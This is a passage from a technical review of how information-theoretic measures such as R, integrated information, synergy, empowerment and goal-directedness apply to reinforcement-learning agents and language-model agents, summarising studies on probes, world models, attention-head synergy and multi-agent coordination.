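|---|---|
| Sensors S | Present observation |
| Internal nodes B | Hidden state, the values that the network passes on to its next step |
| Motors M | Action |
| Environment E | Full state of the simulator |
| Fitness | Return, the sum of rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less |
| Line of descent | Copies of one network saved at successive points in training |

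The formulas for R, A_m and predictive information apply unchanged to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The simulator records *E* exactly, and an experimenter can set the hidden state to any value, so both observed and interventional distributions are available in principle. R still measures retained input, because the network computes each hidden state from the previous one and the latest input. Copies of one network saved during training are as closely related as neighbouring ancestors in a lineage, so the number of separate training runs matters more than the number of copies.

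Researchers have to adapt some of the methods used on evolved animats. The hidden states of deep reinforcement learning agents consist of dozens to thousands of continuous values, so trained estimators or decoders replace counting states. An animat's wiring stays the same for life, whereas gradient descent keeps changing the network between episodes. Researchers therefore freeze the weights before recording so that the data come from a single controller.

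The designer also decides in advance which units connect. In the falling-block game, connections evolved, so it was informative that only some lineages developed feedback between nodes. A feed-forward network has a Φ^Max of zero throughout training, while a standard recurrent layer has feedback between nearly all its units before training begins. The prediction that memory tasks favour integration also assumed that nodes were scarce, which they seldom are in these networks.

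### Hidden states and beliefs

The closest counterpart to the comparison of R with fitness is in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022). The paper compares an agent's hidden state with its belief, the probability of each possible state of the world given everything the agent has observed and done. An agent that knows this belief needs no other information about the past to act optimally.

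One environment, the T-Maze, is a corridor that ends in a junction. The agent learns from its first observation whether the treasure lies up or down from the junction, and has to remember this until it gets there. In the other, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a landscape and senses only a noisy reading of its altitude. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing.

Lambrechts and colleagues trained five kinds of recurrent network, with 32 units per layer, to predict the return of each available action. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs with MINE, which trains a second network to find a lower bound on it. The table gives the correlation between this estimate and return, pooled over all five kinds of network.

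| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, length 50, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, hidden heading | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These values are similar to the 0.55 that Marstaller and colleagues found for R in Markov brains. But the new values come from measurements pooled across successive stages of the same training runs, so anything else that rises during training would also correlate with return.

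Unlike R, this measure does not subtract the information given by the present observation. This makes little difference in the T-Maze, where the agent sees only "up", "down", "corridor" or "junction". It sees "corridor" nearly all the time, so the observation has an entropy of only about 0.3 bits, and R for the state of the maze is at most that much lower than the reported values.

In the T-Maze of length 50, no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return, and the best had about 6.5 of the possible 6.67 bits. This threshold resembles the minimum Φ_MC that Joshi and colleagues found at each level of fitness. But the task requires far less, because an agent that stores the direction of the treasure and moves right until it sees the junction plays perfectly with little more than 1 bit.

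The other bits record how far along the corridor the agent is. They help predict return because later rewards are discounted, so the treasure is worth 4 at the junction but only about 1.5 from the start. Lambrechts and colleagues acknowledge that predicting returns generally takes more information than choosing actions, so the 5-bit minimum seems to come more from the training method than from the maze.

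The experiments also included variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward, though the agent received noisy readings of them. During training, the hidden states generally came to carry less information about these variables and more about the relevant ones. This is better evidence than a high R that the stored information serves the task, since the network discards information that does not help it. With four irrelevant variables, though, the hidden states still carried more information in total about them than about the maze, because they varied so much.

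### What a probe's accuracy implies

A probe is a small decoder that researchers train to predict a feature of the world from a network's activations. A linear probe only adds up the activations with fixed weights and compares the totals.

A probe's guess depends only on the hidden state *B*, so it cannot contain more information about a feature *Y* than *B* does. If the probe is wrong in a fraction ε of new cases and *Y* has *K* possible values, then

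I(Y;B) ≥ H(Y) − H(ε) − ε log₂(K − 1)

where H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For a feature with two equally common values, an accuracy of 98% implies at least 0.86 bits out of 1.

A linear probe can fail even when the network encodes the feature. If a feature is the XOR of two units, the best-fitting linear probe gives both units a weight of zero and performs at chance. Fragmentation alone does not cause this failure, because a linear probe can still recover features when the units hold their sums and differences.

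Like Lambrechts and colleagues' measure, a probe does not subtract the information available from the sensors. Probes can have an advantage over mutual information in continuous networks. A random, untrained network may preserve nearly all its past input in scrambled form, so its mutual information with the world can be high. A simple probe detects only information that is easy to decode from the network's activity.

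### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents sensed only their own position and heading relative to the start. In new houses, they reached the goal in 95% of episodes, mostly by following walls. They almost never succeeded when their memory was limited to the latest observation, and their performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

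The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear probe of their memory detected with 98% accuracy whether their last move had hit something. A probe using only ten of the 3,072 memory values reached 96%.

A larger decoder then predicted a floor plan from the agent's memory at the end of an episode. The predicted and actual free space overlapped by 32.5% on average. As a control, Wijmans and colleagues moved an untrained network along the same paths, which gave an overlap of 12.5%. The control matters because a decoder also learns what houses usually look like, such as that walls are often parallel.

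As a test of whether the maps were useful, a second agent started with the first agent's final memory and made the same trip. Its paths were 85% as efficient as the shortest route, compared with 63% for the first agent. Second agents that started with an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network scored 13 points lower. The contents of the memory therefore explain about 13 points of the 22-point improvement, and the rest must come from the second agent's own training.

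Agents with a depth camera navigated more efficiently, but Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of maps in their memory. Similarly, the animats with fewer sensors evolved more integration. In both cases, the agents with less sensory input had to rely more on their controllers. Another agent, trained in a single house with fixed coordinates, memorised the shortest paths, so it always succeeded in that house and failed in all others. It stored its knowledge of the house in its weights, where R cannot detect it, just as A_4 did not capture the meaning of fixed cues in the path-following task.

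### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck by pushing one the wrong way. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent agent that plays it well. The agent is model-free, meaning its designers did not give it a component for predicting the effects of its actions.

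For each square of the board, linear probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. They did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The decoded plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

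The researchers then changed the plans directly. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and altered its activations so that the squares on the short route read as "never" and the start of the long route read as the agent's next direction. When they did this in the network's last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. A similar test with routes for a box succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random changes. These interventions answer Albantakis's objection that a network may not use the information a decoder finds in it.

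Over the first 50 million training steps, the agent's plans became easier to decode, and its ability to solve more levels when given extra time also grew. This is similar to the rise of R along a lineage, but it happened during the training of a single agent.

R would miss most of this, because the whole board is visible in Sokoban and the network computes the plan mostly from the board. Probes can find the results of such computation because their output depends on how the network has arranged its information.

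### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other;
- the agent sees the full state, has at least two possible actions and does not act at random;
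- the agent accepts goals that consist of up to *n* subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences;
- for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof is a procedure for extracting the probability *p* that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The researcher asks the agent to repeat the action many times in that state and to choose between two goals. The agent can begin with one move and try to reach the next state at most *k* times, or begin with another move and try to reach it more than *k* times.

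A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely, so its first move reveals its choice. If there are 100 repetitions and the agent switches from "more than *k*" to "at most *k*" when *k* is around 30, then *p* is about 0.3. The error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *p* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and a perfect agent, the error bound is 0.065. It falls as the agent handles longer goals, and even an unreliable agent reveals an accurate model if *n* is large enough. By contrast, Richens and colleagues separately prove that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

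They also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the assumption about success, but the average error still fell as they became able to handle longer goals.

They present the theorem as a reply to Brooks, but it applies only to agents that can pursue many different goals on request. Brooks's robots and the animats each had a fixed set of behaviours, so the theorem does not cover them.

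The theorem and the animat result also concern different kinds of knowledge. R measures knowledge of the world's present state, and it is always zero when the agent sees everything, as the theorem assumes the agent does. The theorem concerns knowledge of the rules by which the world changes, which R does not measure because those rules are the same in every episode.

As with Φ_MC in the maze, an agent's competence sets a minimum for the accuracy of its world model but no maximum. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may know its environment well and still plan badly. An accurate world model therefore does not show that an agent pursues its goals effectively, or that it has goals at all. The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model to plan, because the procedure derives the model from the agent's choices without examining its activations.

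Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and do not see the full state. The extension requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin between the two options already achieves half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. Oddly, even an agent that cannot tell any states apart must know the transition probabilities, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve them without noticing. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to observations, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

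### Integration and synergy in trained agents

Few researchers have applied measures of integration, synergy or autonomy to agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The 2026 studies described here do not compute Φ^Max or A_m.

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (Pigozzi and Levin, 2026) comes closest to repeating the maze experiment of Edlund and colleagues, which it cites as a precursor. Pigozzi and Levin trained agents with three standard algorithms on six tasks, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Their measure, Φ_r, is the information about a network's next state that is available only from its parts taken together.

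*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that the number of synergy terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of parts. No one can compute them all for a layer of 64 units. Pigozzi and Levin instead split the layer in two at an approximate weakest link, averaged the units in each half, and calculated Φ_r for the two averages. The averaging removes any synergy within a half.

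They described how Φ_r changed over time using several features, such as its trend and number of peaks, and checked whether these moved in the direction associated with higher reward. On a scale from −1 to 1, this alignment was 0.86 or more in three tasks, 0.35 and 0.49 in two tasks with simulated walking bodies, and −0.95 in Crafter. The alignment of Φ_r did not differ significantly from that of simpler measures such as entropy.

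Φ_r from the first fifth of training predicted the final reward better than any single simpler measure. But all the simpler measures together predicted it better than Φ_r in four of the six tasks.

Half the agents had no recurrent layer, and their alignment was about the same as the others'. In a network without memory, one state can predict the next only because the environment changes gradually and the agent's actions affect it. For these agents, Φ_r must therefore reflect the environment and the agent's behaviour in it, as Φ_MC partly did in the maze.

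Pae (2026), in *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence*, used a similar calculation and added an untrained control. The agent moved through a small grid world and learned mainly by predicting its observations, without any reward. In its recurrent layer, Φ_r averaged 1.42 after training but 2.98 in untrained copies of the network. If Φ_r were treated as a measure of learned integration, these averages would imply that learning had roughly halved it. Training also changed the make-up of Φ_r, with the part that links the whole present state to the whole next state going from negative to slightly positive. Pae's agent is small and unusual, but the control is easy to run, and without it a high Φ_r in a recurrent network is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

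Synergy may matter more when a network has to do several things. *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (Proca, Rosas and colleagues, 2022) links synergy to combining different kinds of input and to learning multiple tasks.

Other researchers measure only what passes between agent and environment. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, define bipredictability as the fraction of the uncertainty in observations and actions that becomes predictability shared by the agent and its environment. It cannot exceed 0.5, and it averaged 0.33 in 21 trained agents that controlled simulated bodies. When the researchers disturbed the interaction, a monitor based on this measure detected 89.3% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for one based on reward. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) applies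 the same measure to agents that control a simulated running robot, also without access to their hidden states. Like sensor-to-motor predictive information, bipredictability shows how closely an agent and its world are coupled. It is useful for monitoring because a fault can weaken this coupling before the reward falls, but it does not identify the outcome that the agent is pursuing.

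## Agents built on language models

The agents trained by reinforcement learning receive a new observation at each step and carry a hidden state between steps, so it is fairly clear what to count as sensors and what as internal states. This division is not obvious in an agent built on a language model. Its network is a transformer, which takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the new text contains a request for a tool, such as a web search, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text.

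The network's context is the text it receives in one run. On long tasks, the program may remove older text to make room, so many agents also write notes to files that they can read later.

### Three choices of sensor

Suppose a user's first message states whether an agent may delete old records on a server. Later, the agent runs a tool that shows whether the disk is nearly full. The tool result ends with a full stop, which is the last token so far. The two answers are independent, each is equally likely to be yes or no, and the network's activations encode both.

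| What counts as the sensors *S* | R for permission to delete | R for the state of the disk | Total R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last token | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| The last tool result | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The full context | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

If *S* is the full context, *R* is always zero, because the activations are a fixed function of the context. Sampling tokens at random does not change this, since each token is part of the context by the next forward pass. *R* is also zero for a deterministic animat if *S* includes its entire sensor history.

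Choosing only the last token as the input makes the transformer look like a recurrent network. This choice is practical because most programs cache the intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the network only has to process the newest one. The cache then serves as the internal state. A program without a cache would recalculate everything from the whole text at every step and produce the same words. Its network would receive the full context each time, so R would be zero instead of 2 bits, even though the agent behaves identically.

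With the last token as the sensor, R also no longer measures anything the network has learned. An animat has to evolve a way to store what it has seen, but a transformer receives the complete transcript. Even a transformer with random weights would almost certainly produce a different cache for every text, so the cache would contain all the information in the transcript. In the example, R would be 2 bits both before and after training. A simple probe is more useful here, as it is with untrained recurrent networks.

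If an agent keeps notes, the analyst must also decide whether they count as part of the agent or its environment. Suppose the program removes the user's first message from the context, but the agent has written "do not delete records" in a file. If the file counts as part of the agent and the context as its sensors, R for the permission is 1 bit until the agent opens the file and zero afterward. If the file counts as part of the environment, R is zero throughout.

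### Autonomy and randomly chosen words

A_m also depends on the boundary between agent and environment. If the environment is the full context, A_m is zero even at *m* = 1, because the activations add no information beyond the context. The next token is still uncertain, but the randomness from sampling it does not count towards A_m.

If the environment is only the latest token and the system is the cache, A_m is the uncertainty about the older text given the last *m* tokens. For example, if each of 1,000 tokens adds 3 bits independent of the others, A_m starts at about 3,000 bits and falls by 3 bits each time *m* increases by one. A_m then measures the length and variety of the text more than the agent's autonomy.

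One could also count only the messages from users and tools as the environment, and treat the agent's own words as part of the system. A_m can then stay positive for any *m*. If an agent picks one of four equally likely plans at random and sticks to it, and the tool results do not reveal which, the plan adds 2 bits. So does picking one of four equally likely ways to phrase the same plan. A_m thus again increases when an agent remembers its own random choices, even if they affect only its wording.

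### The loop through the text

Within one forward pass, activations move through the transformer's layers in a fixed order, so the network is feed-forward and its Φ^Max is zero. The cache does not change this, because it only lets earlier tokens affect later ones. The last layer can affect the first only through the token that the program adds to the text, which carries at most 16.6 bits per step with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

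If the agent is the network alone, it has no feedback, and its Φ^Max is zero whatever it does. If the agent also includes the program and the text, the loop through the text gives it feedback, so its Φ^Max could be positive.

Researchers draw the boundary of a language model agent in different places. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) treats the agent's behaviour as a product of the model and its prompt, which can include memories and written reasoning. Li (2025, *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?*) argues that a language model cannot experience what it generates, but leaves open the possibility that a larger system built on one might.

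In integrated information theory, the borders of a conscious system are those of its main complex and are not chosen by the researcher, as Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. Version 4.0 of the theory writes the integrated information of this complex as φ_s. The units are physical parts that can affect one another, so in a language-model agent they are parts of the hardware, not the layers of the network or the words in the context.

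Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, examined what happens when a computer simulates another system. They designed a network of four on-off units and a simple computer of 117 units that reproduces its behaviour exactly, taking eight updates to calculate each step. The results were:

- The four-unit network forms a single complex, with a high Φ for its size.
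- The computer as a whole has a φ_s of zero. It breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of at most 6.
- Giving the computer a different network to simulate hardly changes its own causal structure, although the two simulated networks differ greatly.
- Grouping the computer's parts into larger units does not reproduce the structure of the simulated network.

Findlay and colleagues conclude that, according to the theory, a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour without having the person's experience. On this view, the loop through the text is irrelevant to whether an agent running on a conventional computer has experience. Likewise, the animats' Φ^Max describes their wiring diagrams, not the computers that simulated them.

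The result covers only conventional computers, which pass everything through a few central components. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether chips modelled on the brain would behave differently. People who think that a system's mental properties depend on what it does would reject the conclusion. The unfolding argument relies on pairs like the four-unit network and the computer.

### Φ^Max from recorded activations

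Li calculated integrated information from the activations of four open models: Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The text came from people who had taken tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or intend. Li expected that if the activations showed signs of consciousness, better answers would give higher values. The calculation had four steps:

1. Feed a question and a person's answer into the model and record the activations for each token.
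2. Replace the activations for each token of the answer with a weighted average of those for the question, giving more weight to the question tokens that match it best.
3. Reduce the thousands of values per token to four, using principal component analysis, and turn each into 0 or 1 depending on whether it is above its own average.
4. Treat the four values as a network with 16 possible states and each token as a time step. Estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence and calculate Φ^Max, as well as the Φ of version 4.0, with the PyPhi software.

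Li repeated this for 12 layers of each model and four kinds of test. As a comparison, Li checked whether a summary of the activations that did not use integrated information separated good answers from bad ones. Li found no statistically significant indicators of consciousness, but reported some patterns in permutation analyses.

The scores rated answers that people wrote and the models only processed, so the study could not show whether Φ^Max tracks a model's own success. Its negative result is also hard to interpret, because the four nodes are summaries of activity, not parts of the model that act on one another, and because Li estimated the transitions from recordings instead of setting the states. A single answer was too short for this estimate, so Li joined several together, which added transitions at the joins that did not occur in any answer.

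### Synergy between attention heads

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) measured integration between components of the models themselves. In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, these components were attention heads, which pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they were experts, blocks of the network that each process only some of the tokens.

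Each model wrote 100-token answers to prompts ranging from grammar correction to creative writing. For every head and token, the researchers recorded the size of the head's output as a single number. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much of the information the pair carries from one token to the next is synergistic and how much is redundant, meaning available from either head alone. They ranked the heads on both measures and subtracted one rank from the other.

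Attention heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core and compare them to a similar pattern in the human brain. In Pythia-1B, a model with saved copies from throughout its training, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Pae ran a similar control on a recurrent network.

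The researchers also intervened on the heads:

- Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than switching them off in random order.
- Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads lowered scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than adding noise to random heads. Noise in the most redundant heads did the least damage.
- Training only the most synergistic half of the heads in a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning gave higher MATH scores than training the most redundant half or a random half. Over five runs each, the advantage over the random half was about 1.4 standard deviations.
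- When the same model learned from worked solutions instead, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

These results show that the ranking picks out heads that matter for performance. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* also treats them as evidence that the core is causally necessary. But the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads were chosen regardless of rank, so the advantage could come from the synergistic heads' position in the network. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would test this.

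The ranking also cannot show whether better models have more synergy, because it only orders heads within one model. Because each time step is a new token, some information that persists between steps must pass through the growing text, much as some of Φ_MC came from the maze.

### Groups that guess a number together

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied similar measures to groups of agents. In each round, ten agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 propose one whole number each, and the sum has to match a hidden target. They cannot see one another's guesses and do not know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the sum swings back and forth around the target, so they need to respond differently from one another.

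Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The first only explained the game. The second also gave every agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

The agents' reasoning and activations play no part in the calculation, which reduces each agent to how far its guess is from an equal share of the target. One measure compares how well the group's total error *V* predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses *X* predict it:

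S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

If ten agents always make the same guess, and each guess reveals the same 1 bit about an error that persists, S is 1 − 10 = −9 bits. If the error depends on the guesses only in combination, as in XOR, S is 1 bit. A positive value indicates synergy, but a group with synergy can score below zero if its agents also share a lot of information. Riedl therefore also calculated the synergy of every pair of agents.

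Games were short, so undersampling was a serious risk. Riedl sorted the values into only two bins, added half a count to every combination and checked the results with a different correction. Riedl also compared each result with those from two kinds of shuffled data, one that mixed up which agent made which guess and another that shifted the agents' guesses in time relative to one another.

Only about 3.5% of the groups had an S that was significant at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. A test pooling all the groups was highly significant, as was the pairwise measure. So the evidence for synergy comes from a weak tendency across hundreds of groups, and the method cannot reliably detect synergy in a single group.

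The three prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups found the target, although the evidence for a positive S was strongest with the plain prompt. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Sets of three agents carried information about the group's next error only when agents were instructed to think about others, and pairs of agents carried nearly all of that information. Riedl takes this to mean that the agents aligned on a shared goal while keeping distinct roles.

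Larger models from Meta, Google and Alibaba gave similar results, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop the sum from swinging. Riedl warns that this kind of synergy also arises in very simple systems and does not imply sophisticated cognition. Unlike Φ or A_m, these measures refer to an outcome chosen by the experimenter, because the error is the distance from the target.

### Empowerment

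Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect its future. In its original form, it is the greatest mutual information that the agent's actions could have with what it senses later. Song and colleagues use the value that the agent actually achieves:

ℰ = ⟨I(a_t; s* | s_t)⟩

Here *s_t* is the current state of the environment, *a_t* is the action, *s** is the state a random number of steps later, and the angle brackets stand for the average over the states the agent visits. The calculation uses no activations, so it works for closed models and does not require deciding what counts as an internal state.

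In a simple case that shows what raises the measure, an agent stands at a fork, and its prompt names the left or right room as the goal with equal probability.

| Agent | Finds the goal | Empowerment over one step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the room in its prompt | 100% | 1 bit |
| Goes left or right at random | 50% | 1 bit |
| Always goes left | 50% | 0 bits |

Over a single move, an agent that follows its prompt and one that moves at random have equal empowerment, because each agent's action varies and determines the next room. Over several moves, the agent with a destination has more, because its first move indicates where it will end up, whereas the random agent's later moves obscure the effect of its first. An agent that always pursues the same goal in the same way has no empowerment, however good it is, because its action never varies in a given state. Empowerment therefore reflects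 how many different results an agent can bring about rather than how firmly it pursues one of them.

Text makes the calculation difficult because many sentences can describe the same state. Song and colleagues convert observations and actions into vectors with a pretrained language model, then train two InfoNCE estimators. One predicts the later observation from the present one, and the other also uses the action. The difference between their outputs estimates how much information the action adds about the later observation. Each estimator gives a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a bound, and the researchers acknowledge that some bias can remain.

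The method was tested with agents based on GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where empowerment can also be calculated directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the direct values was between 0.80 and 0.94. The estimates stayed accurate when the observations were reworded, whereas counting states gave much larger errors. Legal moves had significantly higher empowerment than illegal ones.

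Those correlations concern the estimator's accuracy. Song and colleagues separately compared empowerment with reward and found a strong correlation in the games, web browsing and tool-use tasks. When they added boxes to the grid or disks to the puzzle, empowerment fell further below its theoretical maximum and rewards also fell. They gave agents varied goals while collecting the data but calculated empowerment without using the goals or rewards. Of the four measures, empowerment has the clearest relationship with task success. Song and colleagues present it as a proxy for general capability, which an agent can have without using it for any particular goal.

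### Whether agents use their abilities

A capable model may put little effort into a task. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) defines goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. To measure the model's ability, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 choices by an agent that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If the towers average 15 cm for random choices, 17 cm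 for the simulated agent and 16.5 cm for the model, GD is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

The other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, to build those towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and to do both without knowing the blocks' heights in advance. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested in March and April 2025, made 30 attempts at each task with three, four and five blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only a little.

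This measure accounts for difficulty better than the animat measures do. A model that takes poor measurements can still score 1 if it does as well as those measurements allow. Likewise, an animat with one sensor would be fully goal-directed if it played as well as one sensor permits, whatever its Φ^Max. But the method only works for tasks that divide into known subtasks. It also assumes that a model that can do each subtask can combine them, so a low score may partly reflect difficulty in combining them. Everitt and colleagues report that their measure is distinct from the decline in performance with longer contexts, which rules out one such explanation.

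*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. The researchers first test an agent's basic abilities, then change its environment and give it tasks with several goals. The agent coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult and with goals that required intermediate steps. Irrelevant features that looked like goals affected its behaviour, as did harder tasks. The animat measures fail this kind of test, in which the environment changes.

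The researchers then use probes to look for information about the goal in the agent's activations, before and after it reasons in writing. This again raises the question of what counts as the agent's sensors. The written reasoning becomes part of the agent's context, so a later probe may succeed because the text states the answer. A successful probe before the reasoning is better evidence that the network computed the information itself. Even then, only changing the activations, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, would show whether the agent uses the information.
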